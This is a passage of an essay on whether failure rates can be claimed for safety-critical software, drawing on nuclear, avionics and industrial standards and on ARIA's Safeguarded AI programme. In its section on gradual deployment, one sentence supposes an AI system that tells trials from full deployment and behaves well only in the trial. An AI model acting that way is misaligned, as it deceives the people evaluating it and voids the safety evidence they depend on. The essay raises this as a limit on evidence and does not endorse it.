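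The cap works less well as targets for the whole plant get stricter. Littlewood and Strigini give a required failure probability of one in a billion for the protection system of the UK EPR, a later British reactor design. If the software figure is capped, everything else must achieve one in 100,000, and multiplying the two figures is valid only if the failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby, following British guidance, allowed one in 100,000 for a fault common to both channels, which alone is 10,000 times the EPR target. The cap therefore gives a defensible figure for the software, but the claim about the whole plant still goes beyond the evidence.

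The plant's owner could also claim no better than one error in 10,000 minutes for the cooling model, which three weeks of running without an error can support. The shutdown system would then have to provide the rest of the risk reduction. This suits a reactor because dropping the control rods puts it in a safe state, but an AI system that gives advice to the public has no equivalent.

### A standard without a failure rate

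Makers of airliner software follow DO-178, a standard that sets objectives for developing and checking a program but no failure rate for the result. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the current edition, DO-178C, in which the publisher, RTCA, writes that developing software to one of the standard's levels does not imply a failure rate. RTCA adds that the available methods of predicting one "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

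Aircraft makers still have to meet the target of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour, but the software's share remains unproved. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini summed up the previous edition, DO-178B, as demanding a very low failure probability that nobody can prove and then accepting some other, insufficient method. Some readers called this a caricature. Others used Littlewood and Strigini's result to defend the standard, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate $10^{-9}$, it is right to certify software without a demonstration. But the lack of a demonstration is no evidence that good practice achieves the target. Littlewood and Strigini complained that, 20 years on, there was still little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help. Nobody was counting how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

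The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) also rejects good process as sufficient evidence that a program is dependable. A factory makes many identical items, so a sample shows what the others are like, but software engineers rarely make the same thing twice. The Council accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but notes that even an organisation with the best process can produce a seriously flawed program.

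Leaving out the figure can also lead engineers to improve the wrong part of a system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives the example of a system that fails if part C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B's failure rate is one in 100 and C's is one in 100,000. Engineers without a figure for the software commonly enter an implausibly low one, such as $10^{-31}$, and C then accounts for practically all the risk. Suppose the lowest failure rate they can justify for A is one in 100. If A and B fail independently, they fail together once in 10,000, ten times as often as C. Halving C's failure rate would then cut the total risk by about 5%, while halving A's would cut it by about 45%. A safety proof that assumes its world model is correct can misdirect effort in the same way.

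Daniels and Tudor defend DO-178 by citing its record. When they wrote, airlines had 27,012 commercial jets in service. In nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to DO-178B software that implemented its requirements incorrectly.

### Deploying first and counting afterwards

This record is impressive, but nobody could have had it before the aircraft flew. A generous estimate assumes that the fleet was that large for all 30 years and that each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year. That gives 2.4 billion hours, which at 95% confidence supports an upper bound of about 1.2 losses per billion hours, close to the target. But this estimate treats the software of every aircraft type as one product. A single type with 1,000 aircraft would have flown 90 million hours after 30 years, which supports an upper bound of about 33 losses per billion hours.

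The record is also clean only if it excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong for the situation. Daniels and Tudor list such accidents. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the runway partly because its software would not deploy the ground spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear struts registered weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. The designers had failed to foresee what could happen around the software, which resembles an error in a world model. These accidents are therefore the more relevant part of the record for a claim about world models.

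Littlewood and Strigini accept that society may sometimes have to deploy a system with limited confidence in it. They suggest that regulators could set less stringent requirements for when a system first enters service, and openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini analyse gradual deployment, in which each safe period provides the evidence for the next.

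To apply the conservative Bayesian calculation for a model that may be adequate, suppose a delivery company is 99% sure that the world model in its automated vans is adequate. It runs ten vans for a year with safety drivers who can correct any mistake, and the model makes no errors. The company then removes the drivers. After each year without errors, it runs as many vans as it has error-free van-years on record, so the fleet stays at ten in the second year and doubles every year after that.

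| Year | Clean van-years on record | Vans running alone | Worst-case chance of any error in the fleet that year | Worst-case chance for one van that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.25% | 350 in a million |
| 7 | 320 | 320 | 0.25% | 12 in a million |
| 11 | 5,120 | 5,120 | 0.25% | 0.7 in a million |

By the eleventh year, nine years after removing the drivers, the company can claim a risk of less than one in a million per van. The fleet's total risk over any number of years also stays within the original doubt of 1%. The clean record cannot justify the first year, since an inadequate model might err at once, so the company needs the safety drivers for that year.

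Gradual deployment is reasonable for vans because the company can survive a first error and stop the fleet. If the first error could be a catastrophe, the relevant figure is the 0.25% for the whole fleet, which is 2,500 times the one-in-a-million target. Taking smaller steps would not lower it. After ten clean van-years, the company could run one van for about one day with a worst-case risk of one in a million, but doubling the record would take about 2,600 such steps, and the chance of an error somewhere along the way would still be 0.25%. The only ways to lower that figure are to start with a higher credence in the model or to collect more evidence while errors are harmless.

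The method also fails if the system keeps changing. Suppose the company replaces the world model in its tenth year and installs the new version in every van at once. If the company is again 99% sure that the model is adequate, the worst-case risk returns to 1%. With ten new versions and an independent 1% doubt about each, the chance that at least one is inadequate is 9.6%. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software accepts operating experience from earlier installations only if the functions and the pattern of inputs can be shown to be the same, and warns that uncontrolled changes may invalidate that experience.

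Expanding a deployment can change the conditions the system faces. Vans in a new city drive on unfamiliar roads, and 5,000 vans may create traffic that ten did not. An AI system that can tell a small trial from a large deployment could also behave well in the trial for reasons that no longer apply once many people depend on it.

### A figure and the conditions behind it

Ashmore thinks engineers should state a failure rate where they can, because even an estimate within a factor of ten is enough for many design decisions. Fast computers have made it practical to run enough tests for this on some programs. On ordinary hardware, his team ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, including the time to check the answers. At that speed, a 32-core machine could run the 4.61 million tests needed for a one-in-a-million claim at 99% confidence in under eight minutes. It could also test every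 possible input of a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, about 134 million combinations, in under four hours.

Ashmore's team could check answers quickly because they had an executable formal specification. To check a prediction of the cooling model, the engineers have to wait to see what the plant does. Ashmore concedes that the method does not detect wrong requirements, and that its result depends on the test inputs matching the inputs the software receives in use. For software that runs continuously, a claim of one in a million per hour would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which he describes as stretching plausibility.

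An annex to IEC 61508, the general industrial standard that defines the four safety integrity levels, lists how much failure-free operation supports each level. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, think this annex gives too little guidance and is sometimes misleading. Assessors told Ladkin that many developers just want to enter their operating hours and read off a level. In one typical case, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at level 3, which allows a dangerous failure rate between one in 100 million hours and one in ten million hours.

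At 99% confidence, the log is more than twice what Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires for the looser end of that range. But the annex uses the stricter end, and the log is less than a quarter of what it requires, according to the copy of its table in Daniels and Tudor. Whether the log is sufficient therefore depends on which rate the claim is about, and the client needs to state that rate exactly.

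The conditions for relying on an operating record are harder to meet than the required number of hours. Ladkin and Littlewood require that every failure be detected and that the future mix of inputs be identical to the past one. For an operating system, they count everything between switching on and switching off as one run, and the same sequence of inputs will hardly ever occur twice. They also describe a program whose developers assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. A long record from places with good reception would not have revealed that dependence.

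For software, the book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* rules out relaxing the conditions a little in return for a slightly weaker claim, because programs have many sharp decision points at which a small change of input can produce completely different behaviour. The National Research Council notes, however, that limited tests can be convincing for physical products because physical phenomena are continuous. A slightly warmer river may therefore matter little to the cooling model, as long as the plant stays away from abrupt changes such as boiling.

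Daniels and Tudor object to failure rates for most software, even with conditions attached. They argue that the statistics assume the same chance of success on every run, while most programs keep information from one run to the next. A program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. They also imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. Those hours support a claim, at 95% confidence, that it fails less than once per 10,000 hours, but it will fail the next day.

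These examples show that a figure can badly mislead someone who ignores its conditions. The risk is similar for a cooling model whose record includes no drought. But the program would still mishandle 29 February if the figure were left out. Daniels and Tudor's own defence of DO-178 also depends on statistical evidence, namely a long record without certain failures. Littlewood and Strigini reply to critics of this kind that one cannot wish the uncertainty away. Anyone who prefers one set of practices to another has to argue that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequencies.

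Daniels and Tudor would rather put the effort into better requirements and formal methods. In a 2018 trial with automotive software, a human reviewer and two software tools each found all 48 errors the organisers had planted. One tool, made by Tudor's company, also found a 49th and took 60 to 80% less time. The trial is good evidence that the tool is fast, but it provides no estimate of how often the finished software would fail.

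### What the AI programmes have promised

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its plans have since changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the agency stopped the search for a dedicated machine-learning team because AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the capabilities the team would have developed would soon arrive anyway.

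ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on computer-controlled physical systems and made cybersecurity the main area for demonstrations. First-round projects will run to their scheduled end, and the whole programme finishes at the end of 2027.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, still describes a future in which AI-produced software, control systems and scientific models carry "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety". One form of guarantee would be an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. Her plans for the theory and tools do not specify how low that limit should be or what chance of an error in the world model would be acceptable. She treats acceptable risk as a choice that the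 people affected should help to make. Her numerical target for applications is an economic one, of hundreds of millions of pounds a year once they are mature.

Ammann recognises that a proof's assumptions still have to be checked. As AI systems do more of the proving, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. The programme wants tools that point auditors to hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that check whether observations still fit the model. These would help people find errors, but an audit that finds none does not by itself give an error rate.

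The programme's work on drug supply chains illustrates the evidence for a world model so far. ARIA reports that a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses for the technology. Interviews can help establish what a model should include, but they cannot show how often its predictions are wrong, and ARIA's description gives no error rate. The team could obtain a modest figure by comparing predictions with real deliveries. If 3,000 independent deliveries all fell within the predicted ranges, it could claim at most one error per 1,000 deliveries at 95% confidence, as long as future conditions were similar.

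Cybersecurity needs a different kind of evidence. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of a power grid or water system. ARIA points to an American defence programme that showed a decade earlier that verified software can be meaningfully secure. A firewall handles data in known formats, so its designers have less of the physical world to describe than the reactor's engineers do. But attackers look for the assumption that fails, so millions of ordinary connections without a breach would be weak evidence about the next attack. ARIA's 2026 funding call includes a track for adversarial evaluation. This tests such assumptions better, though a failed attack does not count as a random trial in the zero-failure bound.

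Anyone who uses this evidence in a safety case for an AI system also has to state their confidence in it. The National Research Council recommends stating exactly which properties the system has, how dependable those properties are, preferably as a number, and which assumptions they depend on. If safety depends on what people do, the case should also estimate how likely they are to do it. Littlewood and Strigini say that if they rewrote their 1993 paper, the main change would probably be more emphasis on confidence. Doubt about a one-in-a-million error rate can matter far more than the rate itself, so the developer should report both.

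In 2026, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of nuclear regulators, stated that its common positions still apply to AI, including machine learning, in nuclear power plants. Assessors should therefore treat any claim that a single AI-based safety system will fail less than once in 10,000 demands with "extreme caution". The same document requires developers to trace code back to its requirements and verify it against them, which would be difficult for the weights of a neural network.
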